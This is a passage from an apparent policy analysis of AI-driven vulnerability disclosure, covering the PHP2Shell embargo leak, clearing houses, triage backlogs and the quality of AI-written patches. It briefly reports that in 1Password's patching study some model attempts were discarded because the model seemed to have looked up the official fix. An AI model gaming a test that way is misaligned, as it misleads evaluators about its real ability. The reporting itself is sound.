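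Staffing is a serious problem for Gold Eagle. Moussouris said CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts, and without more funding reports could wait weeks or months. CISA lost about a third of its workforce after January 2025. It has since added more than 200 people and expects over 400 more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, reported in October that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was leaving.

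### Governments that also use flaws

Intelligence agencies collect unfixed flaws because they can use them to break into foreign computers. The NSA does this and also helps to defend American systems, and its director is one of the officials who form the clearing house. A finder might reasonably fear that the agency would exploit a reported flaw or press for a longer embargo. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) summarises an article by Melissa Hathaway, who sees a growing tension between the offensive and defensive uses of flaws but still wants governments to coordinate disclosure, nationally and internationally.

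A short embargo is the most useful protection, because a flaw that will be public in a week is of little use to a spy. The clearing house could also withhold the details from intelligence staff who aren't needed for the repair. An agency with access to the strongest models can search for flaws itself, so it gains less from other people's reports than it would have a few years ago.

These replies may not satisfy a maintainer outside the United States, especially after the US government cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's models in June. Akrites is a more natural choice for that maintainer. But Akrites has also promised to coordinate with governments, so it would need to say which reports it shares with them and at what stage.

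### Who would do the repairs

A neutral body may also lack engineers. Akrites has about twenty members, each lending between one and ten engineers, so it would have about 20 to 200, while IBM and Red Hat say Lightwell has more than 20,000. One critic quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* said coordination doesn't create the engineers or maintenance windows needed to install fixes.

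If Robinson's estimate is right, about 300 of every 1,000 reports are duplicates that need no further work once Akrites has recognised them. More importantly, a clearing house doesn't have to write the fixes itself. OSERA chooses which old versions to maintain, sets the standard that a repair must meet, and contracts outside firms to do the work. A clearing house for secret flaws could do the same, telling one capable firm about a flaw, paying for the backport, and releasing the result to everyone on the same day.

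Giving everyone the fix on the same day could reduce funding, because a head start is part of what coalition members and subscribers now get. Some of them might stop paying and wait for the free version. OSERA's fees suggest that banks will still pay for tested packages and a say in what gets repaired. But the grants announced in March equal one four-hundredth of the $5 billion that IBM and Red Hat have committed to Lightwell. Unless governments or large users make up much of the difference, a neutral clearing house could decide fairly who hears first but still depend on commercial firms for most of the repairs.

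## What happened when the PHP flaws were shared before release

Supporters of all four positions can cite the PHP flaws of October 2026, because the maintainers told many outside companies about them before releasing a fix. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. The two flaws, called PHP2Shell, could let someone without a login run commands on a web server, because PHP sometimes kept using bad data in its memory after an error. Several of the companies used the early notice as supporters of sharing would hope. But the secret leaked two days before the planned release, and one company published the fix before the agreed time.

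### Two years without a fix

PHP's maintainers saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, when a developer noticed it while fixing a different problem that an outside audit had found (PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026). The team suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit it, but nobody found a way, and other problems looked more urgent.

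The security team drew up several competing repairs. Constantin (2026) explains in *A structural failure* that one would have broken existing programs, another could have given attackers a new way to crash websites, and a third needed changes to thousands of third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure and also blames a lack of resources. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

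The Foundation brought PHP into OpenAI's Patch the Planet scheme, and Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a way to take over a server through the same underlying problem. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. According to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*, the security firm Wiz started its own investigation on 19 August and reported its findings on the 24th. Calif took 12 days to find the attack that the maintainers had only suspected. However, the consultant Daniel Card points out in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a person helped by choosing where the AI model should look.

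After Calif's report, the Foundation made the fix its top priority, but it still took ten weeks. OpenAI attributes this to the major changes needed in PHP's core, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The Foundation's staff eventually worked through weekends and around the clock, and spent part of that time coordinating with other organisations. The security team was also dealing with many other reports. Since July it had worked through more than 100 that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

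### Close to 100 vendors under embargo

Nearly 100 vendors worked under the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board. They included Linux distributors, which received the patches in advance. OpenAI and its partners also notified government bodies, including the White House's Super Intelligence Force, CISA and agencies in other countries, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI has since turned the response into a five-stage process for other critical flaws.

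Chainguard joined the response late. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) summarises an account by Dan Lorenc, the company's chief executive. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night the company found the flaw itself, using its own tools and an AI model given a basic prompt to look for serious vulnerabilities in PHP. It got the full details the next day and helped to test the fixes.

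If Lorenc's account is accurate, a well-equipped company needed only the program's name as a hint to find the flaw overnight. This supports the worry that even vague advance notice now reveals too much. The hint may not have been essential, since anyone could have decided to search PHP with the same prompt, but in that case the flaw was even less secret than the maintainers assumed.

### The leak

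The maintainers planned to release the fix at 14:00 UTC on Thursday 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) summarises the Foundation's account of what went wrong. The table adds the first attacks that Amazon recorded on 21 October, from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. It also shows when Cloudflare enabled its filters, from EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026).

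| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers start to spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the coming release and moves it forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its attack working |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Attackers start trying exploits on Amazon's decoy servers |
| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare switches on its filters |
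| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes builds that contain the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

One of the first people to post the CVE numbers was a self-employed consultant with no connection to the organisations involved, who wanted to warn others that the next PHP release would be urgent. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reproduces the post in which the consultant later apologised. A contact had told the consultant that there was no embargo, and had heard the same from someone else. The instruction to keep the news secret had not reached the consultant. Other people were also leaking the news.

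The first posts contained no technical details, and they gave the wrong release time and a severity score that was too high. The maintainers chose not to release the fix at once because distributors were still packaging it, and many users would have had no easy way to update. As a compromise, they moved the release one day earlier.

Calif's video revealed more. The firm deleted it, but copies spread and helped others work out the attack. An independent researcher also published a proof of concept before the release, according to Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*.

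### Chainguard's early builds

Chainguard, like other distributors, had received the patch early so that its users could update as soon as PHP released the fix. It published its builds more than six hours before the release. The Foundation objected that attackers could reverse-engineer the builds to study the fix while other users still had no update to install. It also accused Chainguard of disregarding weeks of work by many parties.

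Lorenc apologised for the stress this caused but gave three reasons for the decision. Finding the flaw and building an exploit had taken Chainguard very little effort, much about the coming fixes was already public, and several security vendors in the group had confirmed by Tuesday night that they were seeing exploits in use. Lorenc says the disclosure guidelines allow early release when exploits are in use, that Chainguard notified the group immediately, and that anyone could use the builds, not only its customers.

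Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, says nobody had confirmed any exploits. On the group's Slack channel, vendors had reported only probing and attempted break-ins. Adermann also says Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team. Both accounts of the notice could be true if Chainguard told other vendors but not the maintainers, but neither Lorenc nor Adermann says exactly who was told what, or when.

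Amazon published evidence that seems at first to support Lorenc, but too late for it to have been one of Lorenc's reasons. One of the decoy servers Amazon runs to observe attackers recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the release. The attempt came through a network that hides its users' locations, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaw. Amazon's analysts found the attempt only on 21 October, when they searched old records, according to Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*. The company published the finding that evening, after Chainguard had released its builds.

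The attempts on the morning of 21 October, which began at about 02:00 UTC, are more relevant. It was still Tuesday evening in the United States, so Lorenc's description of what vendors were seeing is plausible. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, later reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release. However, Amazon couldn't tell whether the attempts on its decoys would have worked on real servers, and the PHP team had found no working exploit in use by the time of the release.

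Lorenc and Adermann therefore disagree partly about what should end an embargo. Waiting for a confirmed break-in will often be too late, because victims tend to discover break-ins long afterwards. But Barnes argues that no embargo can survive if any attempt is enough to end it, because someone is always probing. Thousands of attempts aimed at one secret flaw are more than ordinary probing, and they were a good reason to ask the maintainers to release sooner.

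They were a much weaker reason for one company to act alone. The maintainers had already weighed an earlier release against the distributors' unfinished packages, and Adermann says they kept reviewing the decision as new information came in. Chainguard's builds protected the people who installed them that morning, probably a small share of PHP's users, but also gave attackers the fix to study. This may have added little harm, since the attacks had started hours before the builds appeared.

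### Cloudflare's early filters

Cloudflare acted more than four and a half hours before Chainguard. It switched on its filters by default after seeing traffic aimed at the flaws, EconoTimes reports. DonanımHaber's *Cloudflare, PHP açıklarına karşı koruma sağladı* puts this about nine hours before the announcement, which would be slightly later than the first timing but still before Chainguard acted. Cloudflare (2026) confirms that the filters were on before disclosure. Fastly criticised an unnamed provider for this kind of conduct.

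The filters reached all Cloudflare customers, including those on the free plan. They check both the incoming request and the server's reply, so they can stop stolen data on its way out. Cloudflare noticed attackers changing their requests to get past the filters. Fastly had warned that attackers could learn what a filter blocks by varying their requests, but these attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws when the filters took effect.

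Cloudflare had a better case for acting early than Chainguard did, because an attacker has to infer a filter's rule from outside, while anyone who downloads a build can examine the fix directly. The maintainers may also have agreed to the filters, which DonanımHaber describes as part of coordinated work with the PHP Foundation, OpenAI and Wiz.

### What the early notice achieved

Most major Linux distributions offered fixed packages within a day of the release. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) lists the packages available on 22 October for three releases of Ubuntu, two of Debian, and three generations of Red Hat Enterprise Linux. The PHP project's own releases fixed only version 8.2 and later. For three older versions, the project published source patches, which are of little use to someone who can't build PHP. Ubuntu and Red Hat packaged fixes for old versions, so an administrator running PHP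 8.1 on Ubuntu 22.04 could install the fix without upgrading to a newer version of PHP.

Debian had fixed PHP packages ready for Debian 12 and 13, which still lack April's fix for the wolfSSL memory error. This suggests that distributors can move quickly when they get notice and think a flaw is serious enough. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the PHP flaws were far more urgent and Debian could package the maintainers' new releases for both Debian 12 and 13.

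GitLab's list is from the day after the release, so it doesn't show how many packages were ready at 14:00. Red Hat did not yet have a fix for one of the PHP versions it supplies with its version 9 system. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) warned that a volunteer-run package repository would have no updates on release day and told its users to switch to another source.

Some hosting companies patched old versions of PHP for their customers. In *php2shell PHP Flaw* (2026), hosting.com says it applied CloudLinux's backported fixes to unsupported versions. Customers on shared or managed servers didn't have to do anything, but those who ran their own had to wait for packages. The post also advertises hosting.com's managed plans, and it doesn't establish whether CloudLinux needed early notice to prepare the fixes.

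The effect of early notice to governments is harder to judge. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider disconnecting any system they couldn't fix right away. The EU's emergency response team gave similar advice, according to Infobae's *Amazon detectó intentos de explotación de PHP2Shell días antes* (2026). Agencies would presumably have issued a warning anyway, but advance knowledge may have helped them judge how serious the flaws were. Australia's signals intelligence agency took down cyber.gov.au, the website that carried its guidance on the flaws.

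### Websites offline and attacks

For about 23 hours after the CVE numbers leaked, the public knew of a critical PHP flaw but had no official fix to install. Organisations including French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline to prepare for the patches. London's Metropolitan Police and parts of Wikipedia also went offline. In Japan, the bank MUFG and the finance ministry suspended some services, according to The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*.

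The leak did not cause all of this downtime. Some sites would have gone offline briefly to install the update even if the embargo had held, and others stayed down because their owners couldn't update at once. But disconnecting was the only certain protection for an organisation that took its website offline on 20 October. If it had first heard of the flaw on release day, the update would have been available.

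Attack attempts on Cloudflare's network rose sharply once the fix was public. Prince counted tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by late that day. These counts support the distributors' argument that publishing a patch starts a race, but they don't measure how many attacks succeeded. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that many of the exploits in circulation were generated with AI by people who lacked the expertise to make them work.

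Early reports of break-ins proved unreliable. According to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*, Sophos said that attackers had broken into a customer's system, but withdrew the claim on 22 October after finding only scanning and failed attempts. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, also retracted a report that attackers had used PHP2Shell to breach a European government.

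The first firm evidence that attacks worked outside the researchers' own tests came from decoy servers. On 24 October, the researcher Adel Karimi recorded attackers successfully running commands 35 times across three of them, according to Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026). Karimi had set up the servers to favour attackers, so ordinary websites may have been harder to break into. CISA confirmed on 26 October that attackers were exploiting the flaws.

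The security company Dream then reported the first confirmed break-ins at real organisations. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) describes a campaign that began on 23 October and reached 25 servers, some allegedly belonging to organisations affiliated with the US government. The attackers targeted Palo Alto Networks firewalls running outdated software. According to Card, the few break-ins confirmed by mid-November mainly involved such firewalls, whose owners had left their administration pages open to the internet.

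Attacks were less successful than people had feared, partly because an exploit has to suit the build of PHP on each server. The researcher Yotam Perkal expected exploits to improve, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln told Information Age in *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later, so the number of known victims may also rise.

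Many systems also remained unpatched. Nearly a week after the release, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 32.5 million PHP services reporting a vulnerable version and 11.2 million reporting a fixed one. More than 60 million didn't report a version. The vulnerable count is too high, because distributors often backport a fix without changing the version number. But updates dropped sharply after 23 October, and Tom's Hardware reported that 73% of PHP installations had been running versions that PHP's developers no longer support. Giving distributors more notice does little for a server whose owner never installs updates, though a hosting company or a filter can still protect it.

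### What the four positions can claim

Nobody knows what would have happened if the maintainers had told ten vendors about the flaws instead of nearly 100, so people on both sides can still cite facts that support their position. The smaller group might have kept the secret until 22 October, but more users might then have waited days for a package.

Supporters of including remediation partners can point to the fixed packages for old versions and to the filters that were running before the attacks peaked. They can also argue that distributors needed the early notice. Some were still packaging the fix on 20 October, two days before the planned release. If they had first heard of the flaws on release day, their users would probably have waited at least another day or two for the fix, while attackers made millions of attempts. However, the flaws were also hard to exploit, which protected users,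 including many who had neither the patch nor a filter.

Those who want to share flaws with only a small group can reply that these apparently stayed secret for more than nine weeks after Calif's report, and that all the known problems came in the last six days. With close to 100 vendors involved, the news reached someone who had never heard of the embargo, and one vendor ignored the agreed time. This is the strongest evidence for their position, but it doesn't prove that the group's size caused the problems. Adermann's total doesn't show when each vendor joined, and the source of the first leak may have been in a smaller group too.

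Calif's video revealed more than the leaked CVE numbers did, and Calif would have been in any group because it found the flaw. Leaving out Chainguard might have prevented the early builds, but Chainguard had found the flaw itself after a single hint. If the maintainers had excluded it, it would still have known about the flaw and would have had less reason to keep quiet.

Maintainers who prefer to fix flaws in public can argue that this one was hardly secret. Three groups reported the underlying problem within two weeks in August, Chainguard found it in one night, and someone was trying to exploit it on 17 October. Secrecy also didn't help the maintainers agree on a repair after 2024. In a public discussion, PHP extension developers could have commented on the option the team thought was impossible to coordinate.

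On the other hand, the repair took ten weeks even after it became the top priority. If the maintainers had published Calif's report in August, attackers would have had those weeks to use it. The leak showed how disruptive even one day without a fix could be. Working in public is more reasonable when an attack is unlikely and users can easily block it. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) describes a related flaw of this kind. The project disclosed it, told users to switch off one setting, and left the repair for the next regular release.

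Supporters of a neutral clearing house can cite Akamai's complaint about the race to break the news, and point out that competing companies made decisions affecting everyone's users. But the maintainers were already neutral in that they sold neither AI models nor repairs, and Chainguard still overrode their decision, so a clearing house would have needed a way to enforce the release time.

A shared team could have been more useful for collecting evidence of attacks. Amazon had the record of the 17 October attempt for four days before anyone noticed it, and the vendors and maintainers disagreed about what the later attempts meant. If a shared team had told companies what to look for and examined the results during the embargo, the maintainers might have known about the attempt before the leak. They could then have decided whether to release sooner, with better evidence than they got from a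 Slack channel.

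## Which steps of repair lack capacity

The PHP repair stalled with the maintainers, before any distributor or filtering company had work to do, so faster packaging would not have shortened the wait. Other repairs stall at other steps. A remediation partner speeds up a repair only if it adds people at the step where work is backed up and the next step can handle what it produces. Anthropic and Trail of Bits publish counts that show roughly where the backlogs are.

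### How many findings end in a fix

Anthropic's public dashboard tracks the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. On 22 May 2026 it listed 1,596 flaws disclosed to maintainers and 97 known patches, according to a message in Openwall's archive. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* includes a similar tally for Patch the Planet, where the firm's engineers also write patches.

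| Programme and date | Projects | Reported to maintainers | Fixed in the original project | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May | 281 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, 2 November | 680 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet, 25 October | 68 | 1,995 | 466 | 23% |
| Patch the Planet, latest count | 72 | 2,055 | 472 | 23% |

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about how few flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. As a partial safeguard, the dashboard now lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that when Anthropic eventually publishes the details, anyone can check that it hasn't altered them. The fingerprints don't explain why so few flaws have been fixed.

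The share of reported flaws that have been fixed can be low just because the reports are new. Suppose a finder reports 100 flaws on the first day of every month, and maintainers fix each one exactly three months later. On the first day of the fourth month, the finder has reported 400 flaws and the maintainers have fixed 100. The share is 25%, even though the maintainers fix every flaw.

However, new reports can't explain all of Anthropic's figures. The 1,596 flaws disclosed by 22 May were all more than five months old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about 60% of them would still have been open. The real backlog could be smaller if many of the reports were duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because many reported findings duplicated the company's other findings. But even if a fifth of the 1,596 reports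 were duplicates, at least half of the rest would still have lacked a known fix.

Minor flaws also pull down the share patched. According to a news story on longform.social, Anthropic's May figures put the share for high and critical flaws at 14%, or 75 of the 530 disclosed. If both sets of figures cover the same reports, maintainers had patched only 22 of the other 1,066, or about 2%. They were evidently fixing the severe flaws first, as they should. The split is rough because Claude and the maintainers often rate the same flaw differently, and the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck couldn't explain the gap from the published ledger.

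Patch the Planet's higher share is encouraging, especially since the scheme started only in June and its reports are newer on average. But it is weak evidence that writing the patch doubles the chance of a fix, because projects apply to join and talk to the engineers before the work starts, while many of Anthropic's reports go to projects that never asked for them.

### Checking the reports

Anthropic calls human triage the rate-limiting step. By November its models had produced 37,966 candidates, counting every distinct crash or suspected flaw. The six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real, a higher share than in May. Roughly 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed by these firms nor sent directly to a maintainer.

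More triage firms would reduce that number, but the firms had already confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of these on to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,147 were duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is holding back many confirmed bugs because of limited capacity. By May, several maintainers had told it that they were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Hiring a seventh firm would probably lengthen the list of confirmed flaws waiting for a maintainer.

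Slow triage wastes work too. VulnCheck found 18 published findings that maintainers had already fixed before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's duplicate reports also wasted work, because a maintainer may have to read both to learn that they describe the same bug.

Good triage therefore matters more to maintainers than a high number of reports. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly, without an outside firm's check, in some cases because maintainers requested them that way. In Patch the Planet, an engineer reviews every security report first. OpenAI describes checking each finding against the project's threat model, a document describing the attacks the software should withstand. One participating maintainer told Trail of Bits that other AI reports were usually right that a bug existed but almost always wrong about the project's security model. Trail of Bits selected the comments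 it published, so they are likely to favor the program, but this complaint is specific and fits the disagreements over severity.

One triage partner per project is enough, because a second firm checking the same report would save the maintainer very little work and could leak the vulnerability.

### Maintainers' time

OpenSSL used to receive about nine reports and enquiries a month and now receives roughly 70, nearly eight times as many. If each took three hours on average, the work would have grown from 27 hours a month to 210, more than one full-time job. Reports to the Linux kernel's security list have risen even more steeply. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Willy Tarreau recalled two or three a week about two years earlier, compared with five to ten a day by April 2026.

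Most of the kernel reports were now correct, which adds to maintainers' work because they have to fix the bugs rather than just check and close the reports. As recently as January, the web-transfer project cURL ended its paid bug bounty because of a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that the main problem had shifted since the spring from bad reports to the number of good ones. Bad reports haven't stopped, though. PHP's team had handled more than 100 invalid, duplicate or irreproducible ones since July.

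The PHP Foundation's guide for people who maintain PHP packages shows why a single good report can take days to handle. The maintainer first has to reproduce the attack on an isolated machine, since the reporter's code could steal the maintainer's passwords. The maintainer then writes a test that fails on the flawed code, fixes the flaw, searches for the same mistake elsewhere, and decides which old versions to repair. GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, provides a private copy of the code for this work but doesn't run a project's automatic tests there, so the maintainer has to run them by hand. Finally, the maintainer writes an advisory that lists the affected versions in exactly the right format.

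Anthropic's counts suggest that more of its reports are waiting after the maintainers' first reply than before it. By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports. At least 3,006 of the flaws in those reports had no known patch, about twice the 1,452 reports without a response. Maintainers may have decided not to fix some of the 3,006. The rest are waiting for someone to write a fix or for someone with authority over the code to approve one.

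Outside help can take over parts of this work. The Foundation's Ecosystem Security Team reproduces reports for package maintainers, gives second opinions and helps with severity scores. It also tells maintainers who receive large numbers of poor reports to forward them to the team. But maintainers still have to understand each change well enough to accept it, because they will look after the code for years after the partner leaves.

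### Are AI-written patches good enough?

Writing patches is the slowest visible step in Patch the Planet. Of 2,055 reported issues, 1,376 have no patch yet. Maintainers have accepted 472 of the 679 patches written, and the other 207 are still open. From 25 October to the latest count, reported issues grew by 60 while patches written stayed at 679. The interval is short and the firm may update its counts at different times, but even with professional engineers and strong models, the scheme finds flaws faster than it writes fixes.

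The models can produce patches cheaply. In tests by the password-manager company 1Password, each attempt cost two to three dollars, including basic validation. It is harder to determine how often the patches are correct.

Trail of Bits (2026) examined its own record in October. It reviewed every patch that its engineers had written for the scheme and that maintainers had merged, more than 130 in all. An AI agent looked for regressions, meaning new defects that break something which worked before and which a real user or attacker could reach. The agent had to demonstrate each suspected defect by running the same test on the code before and after the change. Engineers then checked the results. They confirmed 21 of the 58 suspected regressions:

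- 16 broke a function of the program
- four broke the build or the tests
- one made the program slower

There was about one regression for every six merged changes, after both an engineer and a maintainer had approved the code. None of the regressions weakened a security protection. The true rate may be higher, since Trail of Bits found more candidates when it repeated the search. The study leaves out patches that maintainers rejected, has no comparison group of patches written without AI, and doesn't test whether each patch removed every form of the original flaw.

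Models working alone did much worse in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recent flaws whose fixes required changes in several places. The two models made 6,480 attempts, of which the researchers discarded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix. Of the rest, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly, and 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. Correct guidance about the cause raised the share of clean fixes to 31%, and wrong guidance cut it to 15%.

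Some criticisms of the study are sound. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a very hostile blog post, cites the paper's own finding that its automatic grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. The graders were the same two models that had written the patches. For the Linux kernel flaw, they caught 24 of the 248 patches that contained a known mistake. Missed mistakes make the share of clean fixes look too high, so this criticism gives little reason to think the models did better than the study reported.

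The lack of a human comparison is a better objection. The mistake in those 248 patches was also in the kernel maintainers' first fix, which they had to correct. In another case that the post takes from the paper, the maintainers of the web server freenginx rejected a Trail of Bits patch in favor of their own, which let a client crash the server. People also get hard fixes wrong, and 1Password's paper doesn't measure how often. Trail of Bits, which has an interest in the answer, argues that the benchmark misrepresents AI patching. Its reply includes its own data on the quality of patches by people and AI agents. 1Password now accepts that its limits on tools and cost may have held the models back. Both AI companies have since released stronger models, so the 26% figure is probably out of date.

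The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem, because 1Password graded what models produced on difficult flaws without human correction, while Trail of Bits looked at patches that had passed two rounds of human review. Automatic tests can't replace that review. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a manual review of 630 AI-written patches, which needed a separate category for those that passed every automatic check without correctly fixing the flaw. Maintainers are also hard to satisfy. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, asked four maintainers to judge AI-written changes, along with 47 human-written ones that their projects had already merged. They would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

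So repair is short of people who can tell a good patch from a bad one. A partner relieves the shortage if it checks patches itself and gives maintainers evidence that is quick to verify, but it adds to their work if it sends them unchecked patches. Trail of Bits, for example, now runs the same attack on the original code, on the patched code, and again after removing the patch. If the attack works, fails and then works again, the patch is very likely what stopped it.

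Google has enough staff to repair its own code. It fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases of its Chrome browser, more than in the previous 23 combined, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). AI agents drafted and criticised the patches, and developers reviewed them. Google hasn't published how many of the patches caused regressions. But it employs the reviewers and delivers the updates itself, so it has little need for a remediation partner.

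### Fixes that never reach older versions

Backporting has a large backlog too, and it consists of flaws that are already public. Trail of Bits counted the catalogued Linux kernel flaws that developers had fixed in a newer branch but not in older branches they still support. On 18 September there were 337 in branch 6.18 and 2,006 in the much older 5.10. Among the flaws in 5.10 with a severity score, 213 were high or critical. Outside the kernel, Debian 13 listed 4,562 unfixed flaws in its packages, and Ubuntu 26.04 listed 770. Many of these catalogued flaws may be impossible to exploit in practice.

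These vulnerabilities can be fixed without anyone sharing a secret. The patches exist, but adapting them is tedious work that earns volunteers little credit. According to Help Net Security's *PortGPT*, a developer has to compare the versions, trace how the code changed between them, and adjust the patch until it fits. Trail of Bits started with patches that needed no adapting because they already fitted the old kernels, but nobody had asked to have them added.

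Trail of Bits estimates that, with AI, a simple backport now takes about 30 minutes of a person's attention and a harder one about three hours, down from days. At those rates, one engineer could prepare all 2,006 missing fixes for branch 5.10 in roughly six months to three years. Regression testing and the maintainers' approval would take more time. By 29 October, the firm had helped get fixes for 149 flaws into stable kernels.

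Distributors usually backport fixes for famous flaws quickly, as they did for PHP, with advance notice. But a critical, remotely exploitable flaw in the kernel's networking code still lacked a fix in distributors' kernels weeks after the kernel developers had patched it. Early notice could have saved days or weeks in that case. For the thousands of obscure flaws, paying a firm to write backports in the open would do far more good than putting it on an embargo list.

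### Installing the fix

Neither dashboard tracks a fix beyond the original project, and Anthropic warns that a patch there may not be widely installed. Internet scans like the ones Censys ran after the PHP release don't follow individual owners, so they can't show how long a typical organisation takes to install an update.

Most people run old versions on purpose. About 95% of Ubuntu installations use its long-term releases, which get security fixes for years without new features. Trail of Bits also found that about 96% of the kernel packages in Debian's survey of installed software came from older stable series. These users are safe only as long as someone backports the fixes. If the version is no longer supported, as with 73% of PHP installations in October, the project won't produce a fix, so the owner has to upgrade, pay someone for a backport, or rely on a filter.

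Each update also needs testing, and there are now many more of them. The Stack reported that Microsoft released nearly 1,000 fixes in a single month, 121 of them for critical flaws. Microsoft bundles these fixes, so administrators don't install them one at a time, but they still have to check that the bundle doesn't stop a payment system or a hospital's records from working. Trail of Bits' rate of one regression in six changes is a good reason to be careful. If the same rate held elsewhere, an update with 20 such changes would contain about three regressions, though most might affect functions that a given organisation never uses.

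Automatic enforcement can also cause problems. Composer, the tool that installs PHP packages, refuses by default to choose versions that a published advisory lists as vulnerable. In April 2026, according to the PHP Foundation, GitHub changed the list of affected versions in an advisory for PHPUnit, a widely used testing tool, and overnight nobody could install any older version, including a whole series that had never had the flaw. More often, Composer keeps installing a vulnerable version while GitHub reviews the advisory, which can take days or weeks. Maintainers can prevent this by also filing the advisory through a second route.

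Hosting companies and managed service firms are the most useful partners at this stage because they can test an update once and install it for many customers, usually without learning how the attack works. Filtering companies can protect even owners who take months to update.

### Where another partner would not help

Some repairs are delayed because maintainers haven't decided which fix to use. PHP's maintainers had several possible fixes in 2024 but couldn't agree on which programs to break. An outside firm can show how serious a flaw is, as Calif did with its working attack, or test what each option would break, but it can't make the choice for the people who have to deal with the consequences. Flaws that come from a program's basic design often require this kind of decision. One maintainer in Patch the Planet said the reports had brought up decisions made 10, 20 or 30 years ago that were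 now built into the code.

Partners can also do little for an owner who won't install anything, or for a device whose manufacturer has gone out of business, unless they can filter the traffic reaching the machine. They can't approve patches on a maintainer's behalf either. The Linux kernel's security team handled its growing load by bringing in more maintainers, who can accept fixes as well as write them. For a project with one or two overworked volunteers, paying for another maintainer may help more than telling five more companies about its flaws.

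## How secrets are lost through rediscovery and leaks

A partner that adds people at the right step can shorten a repair, but until the fix is released, everyone who uses the software depends on the flaw staying secret. An attacker may find the flaw independently, which is called rediscovery, or someone who knows about it may leak it. Only the risk of a leak grows with the number of partners. If rediscovery is common, an embargo protects users poorly whoever is included, and extra partners increase the risk only slightly. Nearly all the risk comes from the people who know about the flaw if rediscovery is rare.

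### Estimates from before AI

Two American studies measured rediscovery in 2017, mainly to help governments decide whether to keep flaws secret for spying. RAND, a policy research institute, examined a private stock of zero-day exploits. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure, according to a RAND press release quoted by the security company Flashpoint. RAND estimated that other people find only about 6% of such flaws within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*.

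Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate. Of more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, 12.7% had a second, independent finder. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android, and more than 60% of the rediscoveries in those two products happened in the month after the first report.

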